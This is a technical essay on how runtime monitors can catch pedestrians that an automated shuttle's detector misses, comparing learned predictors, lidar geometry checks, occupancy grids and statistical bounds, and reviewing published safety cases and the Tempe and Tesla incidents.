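When the shuttle's detector reports nothing where a pedestrian is standing, a monitor needs other evidence that the road may not be clear. This evidence can come from the detector's internal state, earlier images, another sensor, or statistics about how often the detector fails. Each method can detect only some misses, and a safety case can claim credit only for those.

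### Networks that learn to predict misses

A detector's internal features often still respond to an object that the detector fails to report. In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) used this to build an alarm for a traffic-sign detector. Their system finds regions of the image where the features respond strongly but the detector reported no sign. For each region, it takes the highest value in each of 4,640 feature channels and passes these values to a small network, which predicts whether the region contains a missed sign.

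On Belgian street images, the alarm found 80% of the failures in its test, and 90% of its alarms were correct. With simulated fog, only 76.5% were correct at the same recall. The 80% excludes missed signs that produced no strong response, because the system never checks their positions. If 70 of 100 missed signs produced a strong response, the alarm would find 80% of those 70, or 56 of the 100.

In *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) find missed cars without using the detector's internal features, which a developer may not have access to. They collected 5,184 street images in which an SSD detector had missed at least one car, and trained a separate network to draw boxes around the missed cars. On the test images, the network found 88% of the missed cars, and 82% of its boxes were correct.

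These figures probably overstate what the method would do for the shuttle. Every test image contained a missed car, so the test doesn't show how often the network would raise an alarm when the detector had missed nothing. The published figures imply about 375 false boxes in roughly 780 test images. Even if images without a miss produced only a tenth as many false boxes per image, the network would raise a false alarm about every two seconds with a camera taking ten images a second.

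The SSD detector was also trained on general photographs, while the network that predicted its misses was trained on the same collection of street images used for the test. A developer would normally retrain the detector on those images first, which would make the remaining misses harder to predict. Fixed rules would probably still predict misses less well than the network, because for two detectors, more than 28% of the missed objects were neither far away, small, largely hidden nor cut off by the edge of the image.

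Some newer monitors predict only whether the detector missed an object somewhere in an image, without locating the object. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combines features from four depths of the detector's network. Across two detectors and two driving datasets, its monitor failed to flag between 3% and 21% of the images with a miss. In the test that produced the 3% figure, however, the monitor ranked an image with a miss above one without in only 72% of pairs, and its published scores imply that it flagged most images, including many in which the detector had missed nothing.

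*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. The monitor is trained so that the two sets of features agree when the detector found everyone in an image and differ when it missed someone. On everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of all people, but 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. Three general novelty checks raised the figure to 65.5% at best.

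In images of bad weather, Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor raised the share of people detected only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in the images the monitor accepted. The developer would also have to decide what the shuttle does when the monitor rejects an image.

Testing a learned predictor on labelled misses could provide an estimate of the share of misses it flags, for one version of the detector in the conditions tested. The predictor cannot be expected to flag a pedestrian who leaves no trace in the features it examines.

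### Gaps over time

Tracking software follows each detected object from image to image and predicts where it should appear next. Suppose the shuttle's detector reports a pedestrian 25 metres away, then reports nothing near the predicted position in the next image. If nothing could be hiding the pedestrian, the software can raise an alarm or keep the pedestrian in the object list for a while.

*Failing to Learn* (2017) describes a monitor that uses such gaps. According to Yang and colleagues, the monitor also looks for objects that the detector finds in only one of a stereo camera's two images. A classifier with 11 hand-picked features then separates real misses from false detections. An object that the detector misses in both images never reaches the classifier.

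How long the software keeps tracking an object it no longer detects also matters. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops an object after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses then lead to a crash with a stopped car. At ten images a second, nine misses take 0.9 seconds, and the shuttle travels 7.5 metres in that time at 30 km/h. That is about 40% of the 19 metres it needs to react and slow to 10 km/h, so the alarm should sound well before the tracker drops the object.

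A pedestrian whom the detector has never reported has no track and therefore no gap. If the first detection comes at 12 metres, there is no earlier detection to contradict it, and the alarm does not sound before then. After the trip, the operator can still follow the pedestrian backwards from that detection through the recorded images and count the images in which the detector missed them. This is an easy way to collect labelled misses for an SPI, although it leaves out anyone the detector never found.

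*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) uses data over time without relying on an earlier detection. Its monitor reduces the features of a lidar detector to simple statistics, such as the mean and maximum of each channel, and a small network looks for patterns in these statistics across four samples spanning 1.5 seconds. The detector had missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead in 918 of 6,019 test samples.

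Using four samples instead of one raised the share of correctly ranked pairs only from 68.6% to 70.4%. To catch 95% of the samples with a miss, the monitor had to falsely flag 76% of the others, so it would have flagged almost four in five samples overall. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present it as a supplement to other evidence, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

They also tested the detector's highest confidence score as an alarm. It did worse than guessing, putting 43.6% of pairs in the right order, probably because scenes with a miss tend to contain more objects, so at least one usually gets a high score.

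### A second sensor and simple geometry

A lidar measures distances with laser beams, so it can detect a pedestrian in a dark coat who barely shows up on camera. Comparing two learned detectors, one for each sensor, would reveal some misses, but both might fail to detect a shopping trolley if neither's training data included one. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by checking the learned detector against a geometric rule that involves no training.

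The rule relies on roads being nearly flat, unlike obstacles. A beam that points 5° downward from a lidar 2.2 metres above the road would reach flat ground 25 metres away. At 20 metres it is still 45 cm above the road, so it hits anything taller there. The algorithm calculates the slope between neighbouring points in each vertical column of the scan. If the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm treats the point as part of an obstacle, whatever the object is.

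Because the rule is simple, Bansal and colleagues can calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to find it at a given distance. They then derive a maximum speed at which the vehicle can still stop in time:

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

Here *a* is the braking deceleration, *L* is the delay before braking starts and *D* is the distance at which the check reliably finds the obstacle, minus a safety margin. With the shuttle's deceleration of 2 m/s² and delay of half a second, a *D* of 20 metres allows a speed of 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. If rain reduces *D* to 12 metres, the limit falls to 6 m/s, or 22 km/h.

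The learned system drives as long as its object list accounts for every obstacle that the geometric check finds in the vehicle's way. If the list omits an obstacle the vehicle could hit, the vehicle brakes. In simulation, Bansal and colleagues removed objects from the learned detector's output. Below the calculated limit of 17.71 m/s, outcomes were the same as when the vehicle braked from the start of the run. Above it, there were more collisions.

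They also ran the check on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses, but inspection showed that the algorithm had not missed any obstacles. In 153 cases the label boxes were too large or out of place, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two obstacles.

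This result is much better than any of the learned predictors achieved, but the 7,565 obstacles are not independent samples, because the same vehicles appear in many successive scans. If each scene counts as one independent sample, then with no misses in 16 scenes, the check could still miss something in up to 17% of clear-weather scenes, at 95% confidence.

The check also has known limitations. Smoke, fog and rain can absorb or scatter the beams. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. Some surfaces are too transparent, absorbent or reflective to return the beams, and the algorithm can overlook very low or thin obstacles. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb just in front of the shuttle.

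The shuttle's developer could claim that the vehicle will stop for any stationary obstacle above a certain height if it stays below the speed limit and the lidar works as the calculation assumes. The developer would have to measure the lidar's range in heavy rain.

### Free, occupied or unknown

A list of objects implicitly treats every place without an object as free. An occupancy grid instead divides the road into small cells and marks each one as free, occupied or unknown. A lidar beam that reaches an object is evidence that the cells it crossed are free and that the cell where it ended is occupied. Cells that no beam has reached, such as those behind the object, remain unknown.

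With an object list, the shuttle drives on unless the detector finds an object it must stop for, whereas an occupancy grid lets it enter a cell only if there is evidence that the cell is free. Losing the signal therefore slows a shuttle that uses a grid, but an empty object list would let it continue at full speed.

The speed formula still applies, with *D* as the distance to the first cell in the shuttle's path that is not free. The shuttle may drive at 29 km/h if the next 20 metres are free, but only at 14 km/h if a parked van on a bend leaves just 6 metres of road in view. The grid therefore lowers the speed limit even when a child is hidden behind the van and no detector could produce a score for them. The developer still has to assume how fast somebody might emerge from the unknown area.

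The disadvantage is needless braking. Suppose the shuttle's path covers 100 cells, and each free cell has a 0.1% chance of appearing unknown in each scan. At least one cell will appear unknown in 9.5% of scans, or about once a second at ten scans a second. The software could wait for a cell to stay unknown for three scans before braking. This would filter out random gaps, but the shuttle would still brake for a puddle that reflects the beams away every time. The developer could also let the shuttle drive through small unknown patches, but would have to show that nothing dangerous fits inside them.

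A cell can also appear free when it is not. Software usually combines evidence from successive scans. If each beam that crosses a cell multiplies the odds that it is free by four, three beams turn even odds into 64 to 1. That calculation assumes independent errors, but every beam can pass through a glass panel for the same reason, so the panel soon looks almost certainly free. If a neural network estimates the grid from camera images, the original problem returns, because the network may mark the space occupied by a person in a dark coat as free.

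The standard of evidence can be lower for mistakes that only reduce comfort. Bansal and colleagues point out that a vehicle can avoid a collision without knowing what an obstacle is, as long as it knows which line on the road it must not cross. Placing that line too far away can cause a crash, whereas placing it too close causes unnecessary braking. A safety case based on an occupancy grid could therefore claim that the shuttle can always stop within the space it has observed to be free. It would need evidence of how often occupied cells appear free in each kind of weather.

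### An expected number of undetected objects

Some tracking methods keep an explicit estimate of how many objects they have not detected. *Multi-Object Tracking using Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Filtering for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) represents detected objects individually and undetected ones by a Poisson process, which describes how many there may be and where, without identifying any of them. If *ρ* is the expected number of undetected objects in a region, the density in *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (2025) gives

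P(no undetected object) = e^(−*ρ*)

If the detector finds each undetected object in the region with probability *p*, and the objects it finds move to the list of detected ones, then each new image reduces the expected number still undetected from *ρ* to (1 − *p*)*ρ*. Between images, the method raises *ρ* to allow for objects that may have entered the region and lowers it to allow for those that may have left.

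Suppose the expected number of undetected pedestrians in the shuttle's lane is 0.02 before the camera takes an image. The table shows the expected number after one image, ignoring anyone who enters or leaves the lane.

| Part of the lane | Detection probability *p* | Expected number left | Chance that somebody is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| In clear view on a dry day | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| In clear view in heavy rain | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1% |
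| Hidden behind a van | 0 | 0.02 | 2% |

An empty list therefore means something different in each case, and the shuttle could drive more slowly where the remaining number is high. *OptiPMB* (2025), a 3D object tracker, already adjusts the detection probability based on whether the object is hidden.

The result depends on the detection probability *p*, which somebody has to measure or assume. According to *Robust Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Filter with Unknown Detection Probability* (2019), a wrong value leads to errors in the estimated number and positions of objects. The paper proposes estimating *p* along with them. That should help when the detector loses people it had already found, but people it never finds provide no data for the estimate.

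Treating successive images as independent also makes *ρ* shrink too fast. In the rain example, ten images would reduce the expected number from 0.02 to about 0.00002 under this assumption. If the detector misses the same 5% of pedestrians in such rain in every image, the correct figure is about 0.001, 50 times as high.

The same mathematics can describe a detector's output for a single image. *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction* (2022) treats each reported box as an object that exists with some probability and has an uncertain position, and notes that existing probabilistic detectors already provide the necessary numbers. With these boxes alone, the model allows for at most one object per box. If the detector reports two boxes and the image contains three pedestrians, the model assigns zero probability to the true scene. Adding a Poisson term gives the extra pedestrian a small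 probability.

A developer can check such a term by counting missed pedestrians in labelled images. If the detector's estimate is 0.01 undetected pedestrians per image, 10,000 images should contain about 100. If annotators find 400, the estimate is too low by a factor of four. A successful check would support a claim about the average number of missed pedestrians in those conditions. The shuttle still could not use *ρ* to identify which image contains one, because *ρ* comes from past statistics and barely varies with the particular person in the scene.

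### Thresholds that bound the miss rate

Lowering the detector's score threshold brings back some missed objects, and conformal methods can choose the threshold so that the average miss rate stays below a limit. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, apply this to object detectors. Let *Lᵢ*(*t*) be the share of objects that the detector misses in test image *i* at threshold *t*. For *n* images and a limit *α*, the developer uses the highest threshold for which

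(*L*₁(*t*) + … + *Lₙ*(*t*) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

The added 1 stands for the worst possible result on the next image, in which the detector misses everything. With 99 images and a limit of 5%, the shares can total at most 4, an average of about 4%. With nine images, no threshold can meet a 5% limit, because the added 1 alone contributes 10%.

The method assumes that the next image comes from the same conditions as the test images, and that the most permissive threshold leaves no misses. The second assumption often fails in object detection, because even a threshold of zero only keeps existing candidates and cannot add new ones. If 12 of 100 pedestrians have no candidate that fits them, the detector can report at most the other 88.

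*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports this limit for the detector YOLOv8x. Even with the threshold at 0.001, the detector still missed 11% to 18% of objects, so no threshold could guarantee a miss rate of 10%. The traffic-sign detector of Rahman and colleagues had the same limit. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 25% of signs in clear images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. To bring the miss rate in rain or fog back to about 25%, it would have had to accept every proposal.

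An assessor should also check how the bound defines a miss. One of the loss functions in the paper by Andéol and colleagues only compares the number of boxes with the number of objects. If an image contains three pedestrians and the detector draws three boxes around lamp posts, this loss is zero. A claim about missed pedestrians needs a loss that requires each box to match a person.

A lower threshold also produces more false detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* proposes that developers state how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, a number it calls *λ*. If a box has probability *q* of being real, keeping it adds 1 − *q* false alarms on average, and dropping it adds *q* misses, which are equivalent to *λq* false alarms. The detector should therefore keep the box if *q* is at least 1/(1 + *λ*). With *λ* = 10, it keeps boxes with a probability of about 9% or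 more. This makes the trade-off explicit, but it still applies only to objects for which the detector has produced a box.

Missing candidates are not a problem if every part of the image has a score. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes the same kind of bound for image segmentation, in which a network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to an object. At a threshold of zero, every pixel counts as part of an object, so nothing is missed. But a low threshold again causes needless braking, and the average miss rate can be low even when a whole person is missed. If the image contains a bus of 50,000 pixels and a distant pedestrian of 500, missing only the pedestrian gives a miss rate of about 1%.

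Developers can also bound an alarm's miss rate instead of the detector's. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does this for alarms that respond to a whole camera image. The approach would suit a monitor that gives every image a score, because some threshold always reaches the required coverage, even if it has to flag every image. The monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues would have to flag most of the journey to reach 95% coverage.

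### Combining the signals

The shuttle's developer could slow the vehicle whenever any of several monitors raises an alarm. Suppose a learned predictor flags 60% of complete misses and a lidar check flags 80%. Together they flag between 80% and 100%, depending on how much their detections overlap. If they failed independently, the figure would be 92%, but heavy rain affects both sensors, so the developer has to measure it. False alarms also add up, and if the predictor raises far more of them than the lidar check, the extra coverage may not be worth the added risk of rear-end collisions.

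For complete misses, the lidar check and the occupancy grid are the most likely to earn substantial credit. They depend least on the detector, and their main limits are physical quantities the developer can measure, such as range and obstacle height. The learned predictors may improve, but their published false alarm rates are still too high to let them trigger braking often. Expected counts and bounded thresholds are more useful for setting speeds and checking claims than for warning of a particular pedestrian.

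| Approach | Signal | Independence from the detector | Blind spot | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned miss predictor | Patterns in the image or in the detector's features | Low to moderate, since it usually shares the camera and often the features | Objects that leave no trace in the features, and unfamiliar conditions | It flags a measured share of misses for one detector version in tested conditions. |
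| Consistency over time | A gap in the track of a detected object | Low, because it needs the detector's earlier output | Objects the detector has never reported | It bridges or flags short gaps after a first detection. |
| Geometric lidar check | An obstacle that is absent from the detector's list | High, with a separate sensor and no training data | Fog, heavy rain, glass, and low or thin obstacles | The shuttle stops for stationary obstacles above a stated height, below a stated speed. |
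| Occupancy grid | Space without evidence that it is free | High with lidar, low with a camera network | Occupied cells that appear free, and people who enter free space | The shuttle can stop within the space it has observed to be free. |
| Expected number of undetected objects | Past detection rates, visibility and expected arrivals | Low, because it relies on measured rates for the same detector | The particular person in the current image, and errors in the assumed rates | The average number of missed objects stays below a stated value in tested conditions. |
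| Bounded score threshold | The detector's own low scores | None | Objects without a candidate | The average miss rate stays below a limit, if the detector can reach that limit and conditions match the test data. |

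## What published safety cases and road incidents show

The shuttle's developer can compare its argument for the monitor with a few published ones. The most complete is for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present the whole safety case for SMIRK's machine-learning component, with 34 pieces of documentation and evidence. They built it with AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems.

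### A monitor that cancels braking

SMIRK assists a human driver. When its radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If the detector reports one, an autoencoder checks whether the part of the image around the detector's bounding box resembles the training data. If that part does not, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver.

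An alarm slows the shuttle, but in SMIRK it cancels emergency braking. Borg and colleagues chose this response because, in their hazard analysis, they rated needless emergency braking as potentially fatal and almost impossible for the driver to counteract. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, since the driver can still brake. An assessor could object that emergency braking matters most when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian. SMIRK also has no user interface, so the driver is not told that the braking was cancelled.

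The safety case sets these limits, among others:

- The detector must identify at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres.
- It may miss at most 7% within 50 metres.
- It may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of five-image sequences, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.

Another requirement, assigned to the monitor, is that the system reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. No requirement covers calibration. The team set the detector's score threshold at 0.448 because this gave one false detection per 1,000 images on the development data. On two later test sets from the same simulator, the rates were 4.2 and 2.1 per 1,000, so the detector could not meet the limit without the monitor.

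### How the monitor affected missed pedestrians

The team tested the detector with and without the monitor, first on an internal test set and then on verification data the team had not used in development. The table gives the results within 50 metres.

| Test data | False detections, detector alone | False detections, with monitor | Missed pedestrians, detector alone | Missed pedestrians, with monitor |
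|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test, 61,845 images | 186 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Verification, 92,592 images | 178 | 21 | 165 | 2,927 |

On the internal test data, the monitor removed 173 false detections and added 20 misses. On the verification data, it removed 157 false detections and added 2,762 misses, about 18 for each false detection removed. Each added miss was a pedestrian that the detector had found and the monitor then rejected. All were within 50 metres, where the car has the least time to stop.

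Most of these misses involved one simulated person, a male construction worker. The verification data also contained a businesswoman and a child, and none of the three appeared in the training data. Over all distances, the monitor added 2,546 misses for the worker, 203 for the child and 13 for the businesswoman. The worker's clothing was probably the reason, since the monitor was trained on a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business casual clothes.

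Borg and colleagues report a miss rate of 3.2% within 50 metres, well under the 7% limit. They also check children separately, as the most difficult group, and find a rate of 0.81%. They do not give a separate figure for the worker at that range. If the three people appeared about equally often within 50 metres, as they did in the full dataset, the system missed the worker in roughly 9% of images, which is over the limit.

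The limit for five-image sequences is also inconsistent. The requirement's wording allows 1% of sequences to contain two or more misses, but the results table applies a limit of 3%. The rate was 0.13% for the detector alone and 2.3% for the detector with the monitor, so the combined system meets the limit in the table but not the one in the wording. An assessor would need to know which limit came from the hazard analysis.

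Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK treats that object as anomalous for the rest of the encounter, even if later images look normal. The safety case therefore needs the share of pedestrians whom the monitor rejects at least once, as well as the share of images it rejects.

The tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. The construction worker appeared in four of the 25. Even if the monitor had a 9% chance of rejecting him each time, it would have a 69% chance of accepting him all four times. SMIRK also ignored every simple shape, such as a cone or a cube, in 13 further scenarios. If those scenarios are independent, they support a rejection rate of at least 79% with 95% confidence. The team repeated the scenarios with small random changes and again found no failures, but tests this similar add little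 evidence.

### What the simulator leaves out

All of SMIRK's evidence comes from simulated country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the scenes hardly vary, apart from moving clouds, which particularly limits the non-pedestrian examples. For these, they trained and tested the system on five basic shapes, whereas real roads have dogs, bins and advertising figures. They also gave every shape the same simple radar signature, which may have affected the system tests.

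The monitor has two further limits. It could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders at close range, so the team switched it off within 10 metres. It also examines only the area around a detected box. When the team first gave it the whole image, it showed promise for recognising nightfall or heavy fog but could not pick out the shapes.

SMIRK's monitor never examines a pedestrian whom the detector has missed, but the safety case cites it to support a broad claim that the system sufficiently monitors "erroneous inputs and outputs". An assessor could accept that the monitor removes false detections of simple shapes in the simulator, but should reject it as evidence about missed pedestrians. SMIRK's developers say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

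### Confidence in two worked examples for ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins's stop-sign example starts with a vehicle-level limit on the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. From this limit and the time needed to stop, Hawkins derives a requirement that the detector find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

Pooling frames in this way can hide a sign that the detector misses completely. Suppose a vehicle passes 20 stop signs, each visible in 60 frames. If the detector finds 19 signs in every frame and the last in none, it meets the 95% requirement exactly, but the vehicle may drive past the last sign without stopping. If it instead misses three scattered frames for each sign, it also scores 95%, but it detects every sign in 57 frames. A requirement for each sign, such as detection in at least 50 of the 60 frames, would distinguish the two cases.

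The requirement on false detections may refer to confidence scores. Where no stop sign exists, the detector must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame". If the 99% is a confidence score, a detector that reports a nonexistent sign with a score of 0.98 in every frame complies. If it is a rate, the wording allows a false detection in 99% of frames, which cannot be the intention. Hawkins may have meant that 99% of such frames should be free of false detections. At ten frames a second, that would still allow 360 false detections an hour.

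Hawkins combines the requirements on missed signs, false detections and position into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common benchmark score, from 0 to 1, summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct, counting a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true box by a set minimum. It uses only the order of the confidence scores, so a detector can meet the requirement even if its scores are badly calibrated. The example does not require calibration evidence.

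The figure also does not guarantee that the detector finds 95% of the signs. A detector that finds 90% of the signs and makes no false detections has an average precision of about 0.90 but misses twice as many signs as the requirement allows. Hawkins recognises that the developer must justify the threshold against the original requirements.

For fog, Hawkins adds artificial haze to images and reports that the chosen model still meets the required 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, but the vehicle's operating conditions classify fog as none, low, medium or high. An assessor would need to know which category 0.5 falls into, preferably with a visibility in metres, and how the vehicle recognises thicker fog. The example also allows a preprocessing step to reject images that are too dark or noisy and trigger a safe state. This step acts as a simple runtime monitor, but the listed requirements don't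 set the share of unusable images it must reject.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* gives the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. At least five times a second, the software calculates its confidence that the car is inside the operational design domain (ODD). If confidence falls below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and request a controlled deceleration within 100 milliseconds.

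The requirements do not include calibration of the score, but they limit errors to 1% of classifications and to one false classification per ten hours. At five classifications a second, there are 180,000 classifications in ten hours, so the first limit would allow 1,800 errors and the second only one, unless a long run of errors counts as a single event under the second limit.

The example proposes raising the threshold, such as from 0.80 to 0.85, if tests show too much risk. This is a sensible way to set an alarm because it relies on measured harm and does not treat the score as a probability. However, a developer would need about three million kilometres without an undesired event to support the suggested target of at most one per million kilometres with 95% confidence. A stricter threshold also would not help when the software reports high confidence in a wrong position for the car.

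### SOTIF entropy

Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF Entropy*, turn a detector's uncertainty into a live measure of risk, named after the safety of the intended functionality, the subject of ISO 21448. They run five YOLOv5 networks on each image. Boxes with the same label that overlap closely form a group, and the system averages each group's probabilities for 11 classes. If *p*꜀ is the average probability of class *c*, the entropy is

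*E* = −Σ [ *p*꜀ log *p*꜀ + (1 − *p*꜀) log(1 − *p*꜀) ]

where the sum runs over all classes. Each term is zero when the networks are sure that the object does or does not belong to the class, and largest when *p*꜀ is 0.5. The system adds 10% to *E* for each of the five networks that did not report the object. A result of at least 1.2 counts as medium uncertainty, and 1.6 or more counts as high.

Suppose three of the five networks report an object, with average probabilities of 0.5 for "person", 0.5 for "traffic cone" and zero for the rest. With natural logarithms, *E* is 1.39. The other two networks report nothing, so the system adds 20%, which gives 1.66, or high uncertainty. If all five networks report a person with a probability of 0.95 and zero for the other classes, *E* is 0.20.

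The planning software keeps the vehicle away from a zone around each object. The zone's characteristic size is 15 by 1.5 metres for a person and 8 by 0.5 metres for a traffic cone. At medium uncertainty, the software gives every object the zone for a person. At high uncertainty, the zone grows to 23 by 2.5 metres. This lets the vehicle respond cautiously without identifying the object.

Peng and colleagues include missed objects among the risks their system should address, and their measure can help if at least one of the five networks finds the object. If all five miss a pedestrian, however, the measure has nothing to average, as with the ensembles discussed earlier, and the system assigns that pedestrian no entropy value or zone.

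The main test used a street cleaner whose striped uniform resembles a traffic cone. In one video of 538 frames, 97.7% of the warnings were correct. On a dataset of more than 1,000 difficult images, the system identified perception risks with 90% accuracy and a false alarm rate of 10.8%. The video shows one person in one place, so an assessor should count it as a single encounter. The false alarm rate comes from images the researchers chose for their difficulty, so it does not measure how often the shuttle would brake needlessly on an ordinary day.

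Peng and colleagues then fed detections from their videos into planning software connected to a simulated car travelling at 15 m/s. In one run, the detector initially classified the cleaner as a cone. The ordinary planner steered the car close past the cleaner, while the planner that used entropy steered it around the cleaner. When the detector identified a person with high certainty, both planners behaved similarly.

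The experiment tested four cases, three with high entropy throughout and one with a correct, confident detection. A more revealing test would be a case in which all five networks confidently classify the cleaner as a cone. The entropy would be low and the zone small, so the vehicle would drive past as closely as it would without the monitor. The experiment supports a claim that the planner makes good use of high uncertainty, but it does not show how often dangerous errors produce high uncertainty. The complete system had also not been field-tested.

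### Who assessed the monitors

None of these four publications reports that an independent assessor accepted or refused credit for a monitor. SMIRK comes closest, because engineers who had not developed the model ran its verification tests, the participating organisations inspected the requirements, and the safety case then went through a journal's peer review. Reviewers can find errors, but they do not decide whether a vehicle may carry passengers. The two ISO/PAS 8800 examples are illustrations, and *SOTIF Entropy* describes a technical system without a full safety case.

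Fear of liability may be one reason companies publish so little. Borg and colleagues found that industry partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply responsibility. The team removed most traces of who had contributed what and added disclaimers. A manufacturer with vehicles on the road would have more to lose from publishing a monitor's failures.

### Tempe: detected but not understood

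In March 2018, a test vehicle with a developmental automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle detected the pedestrian but repeatedly changed its classification. Peng and colleagues attribute the crash to the decision-making software, which did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk and did not respond properly to the fluctuating perception results.

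A detector that keeps changing an object's label can be dangerous even if it reports a box in every image. Suppose a pedestrian three metres from the shuttle's lane walks towards it at 1.5 m/s and will reach it in two seconds. The tracking software needs five consecutive images to estimate a speed, but it restarts the count whenever the label changes. If the label switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown" every three images, the software never estimates a speed, and the planner treats the pedestrian as stationary. If the software kept the earlier positions when the label changed, it could estimate the speed after half a second.

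In this example, the shuttle has a clear sign of uncertainty but does not act on it. In the earlier risk formula, the monitor coverage *c* could be 1, but the share *f* of flagged failures that the fallback prevents would be 0. If the detector had never reported the pedestrian, a monitor that checks its boxes would have a coverage of 0. The risk reduction is zero in both cases, but fixing the first requires a change to the tracking or planning software, while fixing the second requires another source of evidence, such as the geometric lidar check.

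The developer can also test how the shuttle uses uncertainty much more easily. It can take recordings of ordinary pedestrians, artificially change the labels and check that the shuttle still slows down. It can run thousands of these tests without waiting for a rare miss. They would support a claim about how the shuttle responds to unstable labels, but not about how often the detector misses someone.

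SOTIF entropy might not have detected this kind of failure, because it measures disagreement within one image. If all five networks assign 95% probability to "vehicle" in one image and 95% to "bicycle" in the next, the entropy is low both times. A monitor would also have to count label changes over time.

### Tesla: cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is examining a similar problem on a much larger scale. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas with the Full Self-Driving driver assistance system after four crashes in poor visibility, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's report *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

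By July 2026, the investigation had reached engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports that the investigation covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In these crashes, sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' performance. NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August to answer 24 requests for information, including one for test records and data related to an internal document about radar. Tesla had begun removing the forward radar from some models in 2021.

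The regulator is also reviewing a 2024 change to the warning drivers get when the system's performance is degraded. According to 快科技, Tesla changed the warning from red to yellow and removed the sound. The warning comes from a monitor whose fallback is the driver. The change need not affect how often the software recognises a degraded camera, but it could make drivers respond more slowly or not at all. A safety case that kept the old value of *f* would then overstate the system's safety, even if *c* had not changed.

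The crashes alone are not enough to judge how good the monitor is. With the 90% coverage and the fallback figures from the earlier worked example, 100 of 1,000 hazardous failures would cause harm without an alarm, and another 45 would cause harm despite one. The monitor would therefore give no warning before 100 of the 145 harmful events (69%), so about six of nine crashes would be expected to occur without a warning.

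To estimate coverage, an assessor would also need records of failures that did not end in a crash, such as those in which the driver took over in time. Each record should show whether the system gave a warning and how many seconds that left the driver to respond. At 100 km/h, a warning two seconds before impact leaves 56 metres, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 of those metres before braking.
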